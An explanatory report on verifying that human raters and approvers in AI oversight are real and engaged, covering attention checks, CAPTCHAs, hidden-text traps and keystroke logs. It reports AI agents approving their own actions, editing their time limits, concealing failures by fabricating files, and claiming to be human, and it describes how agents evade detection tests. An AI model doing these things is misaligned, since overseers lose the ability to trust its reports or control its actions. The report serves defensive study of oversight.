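# Verifying that the humans in human oversight are human and engaged

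## What has to be verified when a human is said to be in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in running an automated system by labeling its training data, correcting its output or deciding what it may do next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the practice to aviation, where the person prevents accidental harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training material. AI developers now rely on such people to produce the judgments a model learns from and to supervise the model once it is in use. Both uses assume that a person actually made the judgments, but a program can now fill in the form or press the button, and a person can do either without looking at what they are judging.

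### A rater and an engineer

In a labeling pipeline, people produce the labels, ratings or written answers that developers use to train or test AI models. For example, a staffing company may pay a worker, called a rater here, to compare pairs of chatbot answers and mark the better one. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described hundreds of contractors who do a version of this job for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Each contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of generated replies.

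The ratings reach the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, workers rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several workers ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, a separate program that can score any output, including those no worker saw. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

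An engineer might set a software agent, an AI model that operates a browser or computer by itself, to work on a company's servers. The agent edits files and runs commands, but at certain points, called approval gates, it stops and displays a request for a yes or no, for example to delete old backups. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the system would request permission before "actions of consequence" and that the user would always be in control. Passi and Singh treat this promise with some suspicion in *The Oversight Fallacy*.

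*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends requiring human decisions at points chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and would let developers relax the requirement as an agent proves reliable. Each approval the engineer does give then matters more, because many other steps go ahead without one.

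### Five claims in one

The statement that a human rated the answers, or approved the deletion, combines five claims. For each setting, the table gives an example of each claim failing while the claims in the rows above it still hold.

| Claim | What it asserts | How it fails for the rater | How it fails for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | A human acted | A program fills in the ratings | A script presses "approve" |
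| Identity | It was the right human | A cousin works under the rater's account | A colleague presses it at an unlocked laptop |
| Authorship | The judgment was theirs | The rater pastes in a chatbot's verdict | The engineer asks another model and does as it advises |
| Attention | They examined the material | The rater picks the left-hand answer every time | The engineer never opens the list of files |
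| Competence | They could have found a fault | The rater reads two answers on drug doses and knows no medicine | The engineer reads a command in an unfamiliar language |

Some of these failures turn up among the people who do this work for a living. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to a contractor who admitted using AI on the job and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. A real person held that job, and authorship failed. Another contractor, who had trained models for various companies, described either choosing at random with "zero attention" or deliberately picking the worst answer. The random choices are a plain failure of attention. The deliberate ones are odder. To pick the worst answer reliably, someone has to read all of them and know the difference, so all five claims hold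 and the label is still false. The claims concern whether a person did the work, and good faith is a separate matter. (These are anonymous accounts from a handful of people. They establish that such things happen and say little about how often.)

Authorship is the hardest of the five to establish, because it depends on what the rules permit as well as on what the person did. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, separates three questions that people tend to conflate when a text looks suspicious: which kind of source best explains the words (attribution), what connects the work to this particular person (authentication), and whether the person worked under the permitted conditions (compliance). Most people would say that a rater who writes every comment and uses a tool to tidy the grammar is still the author. Yet an internal document that Cox obtained bars contractors who review other contractors'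 ratings from using even Grammarly, a writing assistant.

Whether it matters who produced a correct label depends on the rater's role. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, those who supply independent evidence about some fact, and those who hold a share of authority as representatives of the public. If a rater in the first role pastes in a chatbot's verdict, it does little harm as long as it matches the designers' view. In the second role, a chatbot's verdict is a poor substitute for independent evidence, especially if the chatbot is the model being trained. In the third, a pasted verdict is worthless however sensible it is, because its value depends on a representative of the public having made the judgment.

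Overseers' competence depends on what the screen shows them as much as on their own skill. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who sees only a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. For example, an engineer who reads "remove outdated backups", however carefully and skillfully, may have no way to see that the underlying command names the wrong folder. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that responds in part to the European Union's legal duty of human oversight, holds that intervention requires both the understanding to recognize a problem and the control to act on it. It says an organization that gives people the responsibility without those means creates an illusion of control.

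Competence also varies with the task and over time. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who over-rely on agents when they work in a programming language new to them. They also argue more broadly that supervising automation erodes the skills supervision requires, an idea from psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation". Their evidence for agents in particular is early and relies partly on self-reports. If they are right, an engineer who passed a skills test at hiring may fail it after a year of approving an agent's work.

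### How the human goes missing

Behavioral scientists pay strangers online to answer questions, much as developers pay raters, and have already named some of the ways human input can be lost. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) use "LLM pollution" to mean the involvement of large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) in online tasks meant to measure human responses.

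In Partial LLM Mediation, a person does the task with help from a model, which may translate the instructions, polish the wording or suggest the answer. In Full LLM Delegation, the person hands the whole task to an agent, which reads the instructions, clicks through the consent form and answers every question. Delegation in general means handing one's judgment, account or credential to a program or another person while appearing to do the work oneself. Partial mediation and full delegation lie on a continuum with no clear cutoff, which makes verification harder because somebody must decide where "used AI" begins. In one pilot study, a response to an open question contained the sentence "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", and nobody can tell from that alone whether a person pasted it in or an agent completed the whole task. Estimates of how many paid workers use AI also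 vary widely between platforms.

A rater who delegates the whole task to an agent may still appear briefly. Rilla and colleagues note that some agents hand control back to the user when they meet a barrier such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop programs. The rater can step in for a few seconds to pass the check and then leave again. Passing it is evidence that a human was present at that moment, but not during the hour of ratings that may follow.

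Cost used to discourage people from having AI agents complete surveys for them. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agent configurations complete the same survey 40 times each. The three that combined a downloadable model with open-source software cost nothing per survey beyond electricity. The other six used commercial models or services and cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Human participants had earned £0.75 for the same survey. These figures exclude hardware and setup time, and the researchers do not claim to show that anyone could profit at scale.

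The third variant in the taxonomy, LLM Spillover, involves no model. People behave differently because of what they believe about models or have picked up from them. In anticipatory spillover, participants suspect that their partner in an experiment is a program, which changes how much they trust it. Residual spillover comes from earlier use of chatbots, which has changed how someone writes or led them to avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot. In normative spillover, people slowly come to see model use as acceptable even where the rules discourage it. A rater affected by residual spillover can satisfy all five claims and still submit prose that looks machine-made. Rilla and colleagues also warn that tighter controls on delegation may increase anticipatory spillover, so the checks can change how honest participants behave.

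Survey researchers have less to offer on the other ways that oversight can lose its intended human. In one of these, a rater passes the screening and then has another person do the ratings under the rater's name for a share of the pay. This stand-in may be attentive and skilled, but the developer loses whatever it selected the rater for, such as a nursing degree or a place in a representative sample.

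At an approval gate, the supervised agent may produce the approval itself. An agent that operates the engineer's computer may be able to click the approval button or edit the file in which the system records consent. Passi and Singh describe a similar case from 2024, when Sakana AI tested a system for automating scientific research. Some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have shortened the run. A time limit is not an approval gate, but the weakness would be the same, because the constraint was stored where the agent could change it. In a milder case, the engineer does press the button but relies entirely on the agent's own summary, so the approval involves very little human judgment. The summary may also be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, in some cases by fabricating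 files.

That leaves rubber-stamping, which means approving something without examining it. In online surveys, some researchers consider carelessness a bigger problem than automation. Litman, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, bases that view on more than ten years of studying the problem. However, the studies behind his 2026 paper ran from 2018 to 2023, before there were agents like those that now complete surveys for a few cents, so carelessness may not remain the bigger problem.

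The engineer's problem is the volume of requests. An engineer who has approved two hundred harmless requests has good reason to think that reading them is a waste of time. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users confirm prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention. Better agents may make this worse. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent.

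### How much a flag is worth

Any test for these failures makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases, such as agents, that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of genuine people that it wrongly flags. Neither number tells a manager how likely it is that the flag on this particular rater is correct. For that the manager also needs the base rate, which is the share of true cases among everyone tested. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, Schnell's arithmetic comes to this:

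share of flags that are true = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top line counts the true cases that the test catches. The bottom line adds the genuine people it catches by mistake.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 raters have handed their work to an agent, and that a test flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of the genuine raters. It would flag 90 people from each group, so half of its flags would be wrong. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, told Cox that it removes people immediately once it confirms that they used AI. An employer that treated a flag from this test as confirmation would remove 90 people who had done their own work.

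The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common AI responses are. For a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, Schnell calculates that 95% of flags are correct when half of the essays come from AI, but only about 16% are when one essay in a hundred does. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports a similar effect for a survey-screening method when the AI share of respondents varies from 5% to 50%. The method's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random AI respondent as more suspicious than a random human, stayed within 0.003 of 0.744 across that range. Even so, anyone who screens a survey with few AI respondents should expect to inspect several humans for each AI respondent found.

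Employers rarely know the base rate, and it changes over time. Rilla and colleagues report that estimates of full delegation remain low on most crowd-working platforms, but argue that cheap agents make those estimates a poor guide to future risk. Rubber-stamping, by contrast, could be the norm at a busy approval gate. If so, most flags would be right, and the bigger worry would be the hasty approvals that the test misses.

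### Bad labels and empty approvals

One bad label has very little effect. The contractor who chose the worst answers suspected as much, telling Cox that hundreds of other people were rating too. When a developer combines many ratings, random errors partly cancel out, but raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to share its errors, which don't cancel. Their agreement with one another may even rise. That could hide the problem, because Coyne lists agreement between annotators as one of the two main ways to validate labels. The reward model then extends these errors to outputs that nobody rated, and they reach every user through the finished chatbot. The developer can discard a suspect rater's work at any point before training.

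When an engineer approves an agent's action without reading it, the action goes ahead, and there are no other engineers' judgments to average out the error. The action may also be irreversible. Mitchell and colleagues say agents may delete files, make unauthorized payments and expose private data. A check that finds a week later that the engineer was not reading comes too late to save backups the agent has deleted.

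The difference shrinks when developers reuse approvals as training data, because the engineer then becomes a rater without knowing it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads fluently, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then pushes the agent toward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next approval even less meaningful. They do not demonstrate this loop in a deployed system, but it requires only a developer who treats approval as a measure of quality.

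## Attention checks, CAPTCHAs and trap questions

The easiest way to check whether someone is reading is to hide an instruction in the text. Survey researchers call a question that does this an instructed-response item. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a study of how people judge political sources, used four. One began like the questions around it, with an impartial expert and a government policy, but then had the instruction to "just put an answer of 73". The other three had participants set a slider to 20. The researchers excluded anyone who missed any of the four.

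An attention check placed among a rater's chatbot comparisons could tell the rater to pick the right-hand answer, which would expose someone who always picks the left-hand one. Passing shows only that the rater read that item, not that their judgment is good. Developers measure judgment with items whose correct answers they already know.

Other traps depend on claims that almost nobody could truthfully make. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a Pew Research Center test of 11,114 Americans who took an online survey in November 2024. Pew asked whether they used a social network that does not exist, had received payments from a railroad agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station or had served on a rare class of icebreaker. Some 18% said yes to at least one. Removing them cut the share who said yes to at least 10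 of 15 other yes/no questions from 7% to 1%, and the share of problematic written answers from 12% to 7%. The traps evidently removed much bad data, but Pew could not count the honest people among the 18%. Mercer also warns that many attention checks miss most bogus respondents and confuse legitimate ones.

Researchers designed these checks for careless people. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* pointed out in January 2026 that the checks were not designed for an opponent that adapts. A language model processes every word of a question, so it easily follows an instruction that a bored person would skip.

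### Westwood's synthetic respondent

The best-known demonstration is Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, which appeared in 2025 in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Westwood built a "synthetic respondent", a program that uses a language model to answer surveys as an invented person and imitates human timing and input. The main model was OpenAI's o4-mini, and the analysis covers 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions.

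Westwood tested the program on 20 attention checks from the research literature, running each 300 times with a new invented persona each time. Some were instructed-response items, and others tested comprehension or logic, on the theory that someone who skims a passage cannot reason about it. In a similar exercise elsewhere in the paper, the program read about two responses to an epidemic, one with a fixed death toll and one that was a gamble, and had to say which had the more certain effect. Across the 6,000 attention-check trials, the program made 10 errors, a pass rate of 99.8%, and it also never claimed to have visited the moon or been president.

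One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. o4-mini typed 17 every time, as did seven of nine other models. Westwood's prompt had told the model to respond as a human would, so the result shows how easily an instruction overrides whatever training a model has had against misrepresenting itself. Models may misrepresent themselves even without that instruction. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) ran Operator, an early OpenAI agent, through a survey 100 times in March and April 2025. It answered that it was human every time, although no prompt told it to pretend.

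Westwood generated most of the answers without the part of the program that operates a browser, so the 99.8% describes the model's answers, not whether it could get through a live survey with safeguards. Westwood also had no human comparison group. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in a reply that PNAS rejected, object that Westwood and two follow-up papers overstate their case and conflate distinct risks. One of these critics works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Westwood concedes part of this, agreeing that an attacker would first have to create accounts and get a survey company to select them. But later evidence supports Westwood on the narrower question of attention checks. *Brief Commentary*, a 2026 article on detecting AI agents in online research, reports that traditional attention checks caught 2.3% of 526 agents.

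### What a pass is worth

Suppose a share *h* of people and a share *m* of programs pass a test. A pass multiplies the odds that the respondent is human by *h*/*m*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *m*).

For Westwood's program, *m* was 0.998. If 95% of people pass the same checks, passing slightly lowers the odds that a respondent is human, and failing raises them 25-fold. A manager who used these checks to screen out programs would remove 5% of the people but only 0.2% of the programs.

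A test of ability separates humans from machines only while machines are worse at it. Making the test harder helps only if it lowers machines' scores more than people's, and Westwood warns that harder tasks may exclude non-native speakers and people with less education.

But a test can also target something that models do too well, or something that people do readily and models refuse to do. The best evidence for this so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The study tried 12 tests on commercial agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, which confirmed that they were human. Five tests each flagged fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of agents running on simple instructions. One measured typing, one was a question that people should fail, two used hidden text, and one was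 a CAPTCHA that scores behavior. None of them depends on agents being less able than people. The other seven were of little use, either because agents nearly always passed them or because more than 16% of the verified humans failed.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA tests only ability, so it stops distinguishing humans from software once software gains that ability. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) describes how websites began with distorted text, moved to photographs when software learned to read the text, and moved to game-like logic puzzles when software learned to recognize the photographs. Agents that operate a browser can now solve many of those puzzles too.

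Three studies from 2026 measured how well AI can solve CAPTCHAs. Liu and colleagues compared older puzzles with 27 new types of their own. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) scored agents first on the answer alone, then on whether their clicks and drags also fitted a genuine attempt. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a large set of puzzles and trained a small model on some of them.

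| Study | Puzzles | Share solved by software | Share solved by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | Two older logic puzzles | 80–100% (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2) | – |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | 27 new types | Under 10% | Near 100% |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Eight types, answer checked | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6), 71.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 65.8% (GPT-5.4) | – |
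| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | The same eight, clicks and drags checked too | 23.8%, 45.0% and 26.3%, in the same order | – |
| *CaptchaArena*, September 2026 | 20 types | 49.4–69.2% (three commercial models), 71.7% (the small trained model) | 94.1% |

A program can get in even if it passes less often than people do. Liu and colleagues regard even a 50% pass rate as a critical failure, because one success is enough. If a program passes each try with probability *p* and the site allows *k* independent tries, its chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 45% pass rate, the best score under Song's stricter check, a program has an 83% chance of getting in within three tries.

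The single-digit scores on the new puzzles are less reassuring than they look because the models had not trained on them. The small model in *CaptchaArena* solved 11.4% of the puzzles before training and 71.7% after. Much of its early failure came from never submitting an answer, not from poor vision. Liu's puzzles come from a generator that can produce an almost unlimited number, which prevents memorizing the answers but could also provide unlimited training examples. None of these studies included the models released in the autumn of 2026, so current pass rates are probably higher.

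CAPTCHAs performed worse in tests on a live service. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that software passed Google's reCAPTCHA, one of the most widely used CAPTCHA services, in 92.6% of sessions.

A CAPTCHA beside the "approve" button would thus be weak evidence that the engineer is present at the approval gate, since the agent requesting approval may be able to solve it. It also wouldn't show that the engineer had opened the list of files.

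### Text that only software reads

A researcher can hide an instruction on a page in white or transparent letters, such as one to mention an irrelevant word in the answer. People don't see it, but a program that reads the page's underlying text may follow it. The trap can also catch a rater who copies the page into a chatbot, because the hidden words may be copied along with the visible ones. It is therefore one of the few tests here that can help show whether a person wrote the answer, as well as whether a person was present.

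Rilla, Werner and colleagues used this trap alongside others in a study on Prolific, reported in their 2025 preprint *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. Their hidden word was "hazelnut", and 1.6% of participants (16 people) included it. A version of reCAPTCHA with a checkbox and occasional picture puzzles stopped 0.2%. Another version, which scores each visitor from 0 to 1 on behavior and past activity, put 2.7% below the researchers' threshold. The researchers also blocked pasting, and 4.7% tried to copy or paste.

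These percentages are shares of all participants, not measures of accuracy. Nobody knew how many participants had used AI, so the sensitivity and false positive rate of each measure can't be calculated from them. The overlap between the measures is more informative. Only 2 of the 16 "hazelnut" participants had low behavior scores, so anyone relying on the score alone would have kept the other 14. A few participants passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers.

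Whether hidden text catches an agent depends on how the agent reads the page. In spring 2025, Martherus and colleagues asked for the highest number in a list but hid the highest one. Operator picked the highest visible number in every run, apparently because it read the page much as a person would. Hidden instructions later worked on many of the commercial agents that Zhang and colleagues tested for their 2026 paper. Rilla and colleagues nevertheless expect that advanced agents may learn to notice and ignore such instructions.

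### Questions that people should fail

An ordinary shibboleth is a question that members of a group can answer and outsiders cannot, such as a diagnostic question in a survey of doctors. Martherus and colleagues use "reverse shibboleth" for a question that the intended group, here humans, should get wrong. One of their three questions was a request for a short program in Fortran, an old programming language. Operator wrote the program correctly in 97 of 100 runs and answered that it did not know how in the other three. It answered the other two questions correctly every time.

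An AI program can evade a reverse shibboleth by feigning ignorance. Westwood's program declined 97.7% of such tasks, including every request for Fortran code. However, Westwood had developed the prompt partly on questions meant to expose superhuman ability, so the result shows what a designer can achieve with the test in mind and is weaker evidence about reverse shibboleths in general. Zhang and colleagues gave commercial agents an enhanced version of Westwood's prompt and left them to work alone. The researchers' five tests together caught every agent, but the typing measure alone would have done so too, so the result doesn't show how many the reverse shibboleth would have caught.

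Feigning ignorance convincingly is also hard. Westwood's program named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, a score Westwood calls unrealistically high for a typical person.

Refusals can also reveal that a respondent is a model. On a questionnaire about the desire for disorder, Westwood's program never endorsed two of the statements, probably because of its safety training, but Westwood found that a small change to the prompt fixed this. In 2025, Operator declined to record a video of itself. Such tests depend on a company's current rules for its product, which the company can change with the next release.

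Reverse shibboleths have a drawback in labeling pipelines, because developers hire some raters for knowledge that most people don't have. A Fortran question given to experienced programmers would flag some of the best of them.

### Pictures that mislead vision models

Agents that work from screenshots see the same page as the user but may interpret it differently. For example, a question might show a drawing that resembles a famous illusion in which two equal lines look unequal, but with lines that really are unequal. A person would judge the lines by looking at them, while a model may recognize the illusion and give the textbook answer, that they are equal. Rilla and colleagues recommend variations on illusions for this reason, but warn that the protection may be temporary.

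*Brief Commentary* proposes turning weaknesses of vision models documented in the computer science literature into survey questions. Its six "cognitive traps" caught 97.1% of the same 526 agents that attention checks had almost entirely missed. The agents included ChatGPT Agent and Google's Project Mariner. The traps also flagged 4.1% of 1,007 participants on Prolific. At those rates, if one respondent in twenty were an agent, about 45% of those flagged would be people. The actual false positive rate may be a little lower, since some of the Prolific participants could have been using agents.

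Tests on 34 models released over two years showed uneven progress in getting past the traps. *Brief Commentary* attributes this to each new design removing some weaknesses and introducing others. If that continues, researchers can keep finding new traps, but they will have to check the old ones against every major release.

*GestaltBench* (November 2026) tests whether people and models can find a figure, such as a zebra, hidden in a larger image. It shows that people now outperform models on some of these puzzles but not others. On one family of images, people were right 68.6% of the time and models 47.4%. On another, the best model scored 88.2% and people 71.4%. A check that used a single puzzle from the first family, where people do better, would still turn away nearly a third of them.

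### When the other side knows the test

The five tests that worked for Zhang and colleagues flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person. Online, they flagged from 6% of participants on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, reached through the company CloudResearch. If the tests flag genuine online participants as often as they flagged the in-person group, roughly two in five of the Prolific flags are false, against about one in thirty of the Mechanical Turk flags. The true shares of false flags could be higher, because people at home may look things up or paste text without using an agent.

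The tests were less effective when a person helped the agent. They flagged two thirds of the runs in which someone assisted ChatGPT Atlas, one of the commercial agents, though the researchers think a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. The researchers also caution that the tests may miss people who use a model to improve their own answers.

Zhang and colleagues then invited outside experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer knew every test and could practice on the survey. The finished agent was never caught, although its designer did not try to evade reCAPTCHA. The researchers advise changing the tests often, because the designer's knowledge of them let the agent escape detection.

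The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that took people 8.2 minutes and paid $1. Using it to cheat on that survey would lose money, which the researchers find somewhat reassuring. But $6.23 for 8.2 minutes of human work comes to about $46 an hour, so a specialist rater who earns more than that and is paid by the task could already profit from using the agent. Such a rater may also spend weeks on the same project, which gives them time to learn where the traps are.

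## Typing, pasting and window-switching records

A rater who has learned where the trap questions are can avoid them, but every written answer still has to be entered into the page. Paradata are records of how a person did a task, such as timing, keystrokes, pastes and pointer movement, rather than the answer itself. They can show, for example, that a rater's critique appeared all at once, moments after the rater came back from another window, which is mainly evidence about whether the rater wrote it.

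### What a web page can record

Raters don't have to install anything, because an ordinary web page can run the logging script. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes one such logger. For each key or mouse press, it records when the press began and ended, the cursor's position, the pause since the last event and the resulting change to the text. It also labels the change as typing, deletion, pasting or replacement. The logger works only inside the page's own text boxes.

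Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, also recorded window switching. A web page can detect when the user moves to another tab or program and when they return, but not where they went. It also can't detect the use of a phone, and a screenshot of the question leaves no record of copying.

Xu and Malkin also stored the copied and pasted text. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises against capturing anything sensitive and recommends logging only patterns, such as whether text was typed or pasted. This is less intrusive for workers but makes a flag harder to check, because a reviewer who can't read the pasted text may not be able to tell a chatbot's paragraph from a quotation.

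### A 400-character answer

Suppose a rater has to write a short critique of two chatbot answers. The rater copies the prompt and both answers, leaves the window for 52 seconds, and pastes 380 characters three seconds after returning. The rater then types 26 characters, deletes 6 and submits a 400-character critique.

The simplest check compares the number of keystrokes with the length of the answer. Crossley and colleagues provide rough figures for someone who types everything. The final text contained 82% of the characters people typed when they composed an essay and 95% when they retyped an existing one. The table applies those rates to a 400-character answer and assumes one backspace press for each deleted character.

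| How the answer was entered | Characters typed | Characters deleted | Keystrokes | Keystrokes per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed at the keyboard | 488 | 88 | 576 | 1.44 |
| Retyped from another source | 421 | 21 | 442 | 1.11 |
| Pasted and touched up | 26 | 6 | 32 | 0.08 |

A cutoff of half a keystroke per character would flag the pasted answer and neither of the others. No cutoff would reliably separate composing from retyping, because people who compose differ so much in how often they delete. A tidy writer, one standard deviation above the average, keeps about 93% of what they type, which is nearly the same as someone copying. (The essays averaged 365 words, so the rates for a short critique may differ.)

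People normally switch windows before pasting text from outside the page, so the reviewer looks for a copy, time away from the page and a paste, in that order. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged people who pasted at least once for every open question, since someone who sends screenshots to a chatbot doesn't need to copy any text.

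The last step is to check by hand where the text in the flagged answer came from, since 32 keystrokes can't produce 400 characters. The paste is legitimate if it matches something the rater typed earlier or a passage from the task. Sometimes the pasted text includes evidence of its source. Xu and Malkin found one paste that contained "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button in ChatGPT. The participant had deleted those words before submitting, so they appeared only in the log.

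When text appears without being typed, the log shows only that it came from outside the page. Some people write in a word processor and paste the result, and dictation software can produce text without keystrokes. The reviewer infers AI use from other evidence.

### How many workers use AI

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI to do their tasks. In June 2023 they paid workers on Mechanical Turk to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words, a tedious task that a chatbot can do easily. They trained a classifier on summaries written before ChatGPT's release and on summaries ChatGPT produced, then ran it on 46 new summaries from the workers. It labeled 33% as AI-written with a strict cutoff and 46% with a looser one. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence intervals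 together run from 20% to 61%.

Veselovsky and colleagues used keystrokes only to check the classifier. It labeled all five summaries whose writers had pasted nothing as human, which is reassuring. The other 41 involved pasting, and under the strict cutoff the classifier labeled 26 of those as human too. Many workers had just copied phrases from the abstract, so a single paste is very weak evidence that a summary was machine-written.

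The same group repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific that July and estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*).

More recent studies of Prolific used keystrokes directly and found lower figures. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* in 2026, covers three studies with 928 participants from May to July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or made far too few keystrokes for the length of the answer, then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with their final text by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted answers that appeared to come from AI or another outside source, despite measures to deter this. Flagged participants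 were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, so some people may have been using several accounts.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy under five conditions. A basic five-minute survey ran on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Prolific also had a longer version and one that asked people not to use AI, while Mechanical Turk had one that blocked copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin counted respondents as suspects if the copy-and-paste rules flagged them or they admitted to using AI. On the basic survey, 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk were suspects.

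Estimates are much lower for AI that completes the whole survey. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that used a detector built by Prolific, which also funded the work. The detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier test, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. However, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of people would still flag none of 124 more than a quarter of the time. That error rate could account for every flag at the 12 companies, so the true share there may have been close to zero. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not released the detector.

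| Source | Workers | Basis | Share suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | 44 on Mechanical Turk | Text classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | 168 on Prolific | Text classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, May–July 2025 | 928 on Prolific | Pastes and keystroke counts, checked by hand | About 9% |
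| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | 50 on Prolific | Copying, pasting and self-reports | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | 49 on Mechanical Turk | Copying, pasting and self-reports | 83.7% |
| Retraction Watch | About 4,800 responses from 12 companies | Prolific's detector, for whole surveys | Under 1% |
| Retraction Watch | 400 responses from Mechanical Turk | Prolific's detector, for whole surveys | About 16% |

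The drop on Prolific from a third to under a tenth doesn't show that people there gave up chatbots, because people are far more tempted to hand over summarizing a medical abstract than saying how they feel about drones, and a classifier measures different things from a keystroke log. Workers' own reports fall somewhere in between. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey in which about two thirds said they had never used a language model on open-ended survey questions and fewer than 10% said they did so very often.

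Mechanical Turk does poorly on every measure researchers have used, but AI may not be the cause of some of its problems. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of Mechanical Turk participants came from closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated work. Retraction Watch reports that the responses flagged on the platform were of poor quality and probably came from old-fashioned scripts.

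These numbers matter to researchers who build and test AI models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 58 had done so to evaluate models and 38 to train them. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI-written answers, and six of those 44 had kept such answers in their data without any special treatment.

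### No answer key

Xu and Malkin never knew for certain who had used AI. Their rules caught everyone they already suspected, but this wasn't an independent test because they wrote the rules after reading the responses and logs. They had hoped to get known cases from a pilot in which they randomly assigned 88 students to use AI or work without it. But the students didn't behave like online workers, who, for instance, often browse other sites during a survey.

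Participants' answers about whom they would like to have dinner with give some support to the rules. Of the 46 people flagged, 16 chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153. The rules ignored the content of the answers, so a difference that large suggests the rules were detecting real chatbot use.

Window switching did much worse on its own. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who had left the page at least as often as there were open questions. This agreed with the main rules for 79.9% of participants, which sounds respectable until one notices that flagging nobody would have agreed for 76.9%. A better summary is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are true:

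F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Window switching scored .545 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures only agreement with the other rules, which may themselves be wrong. Some people leave a page to answer a message or look up a word, and others use a chatbot on a second device without switching windows.

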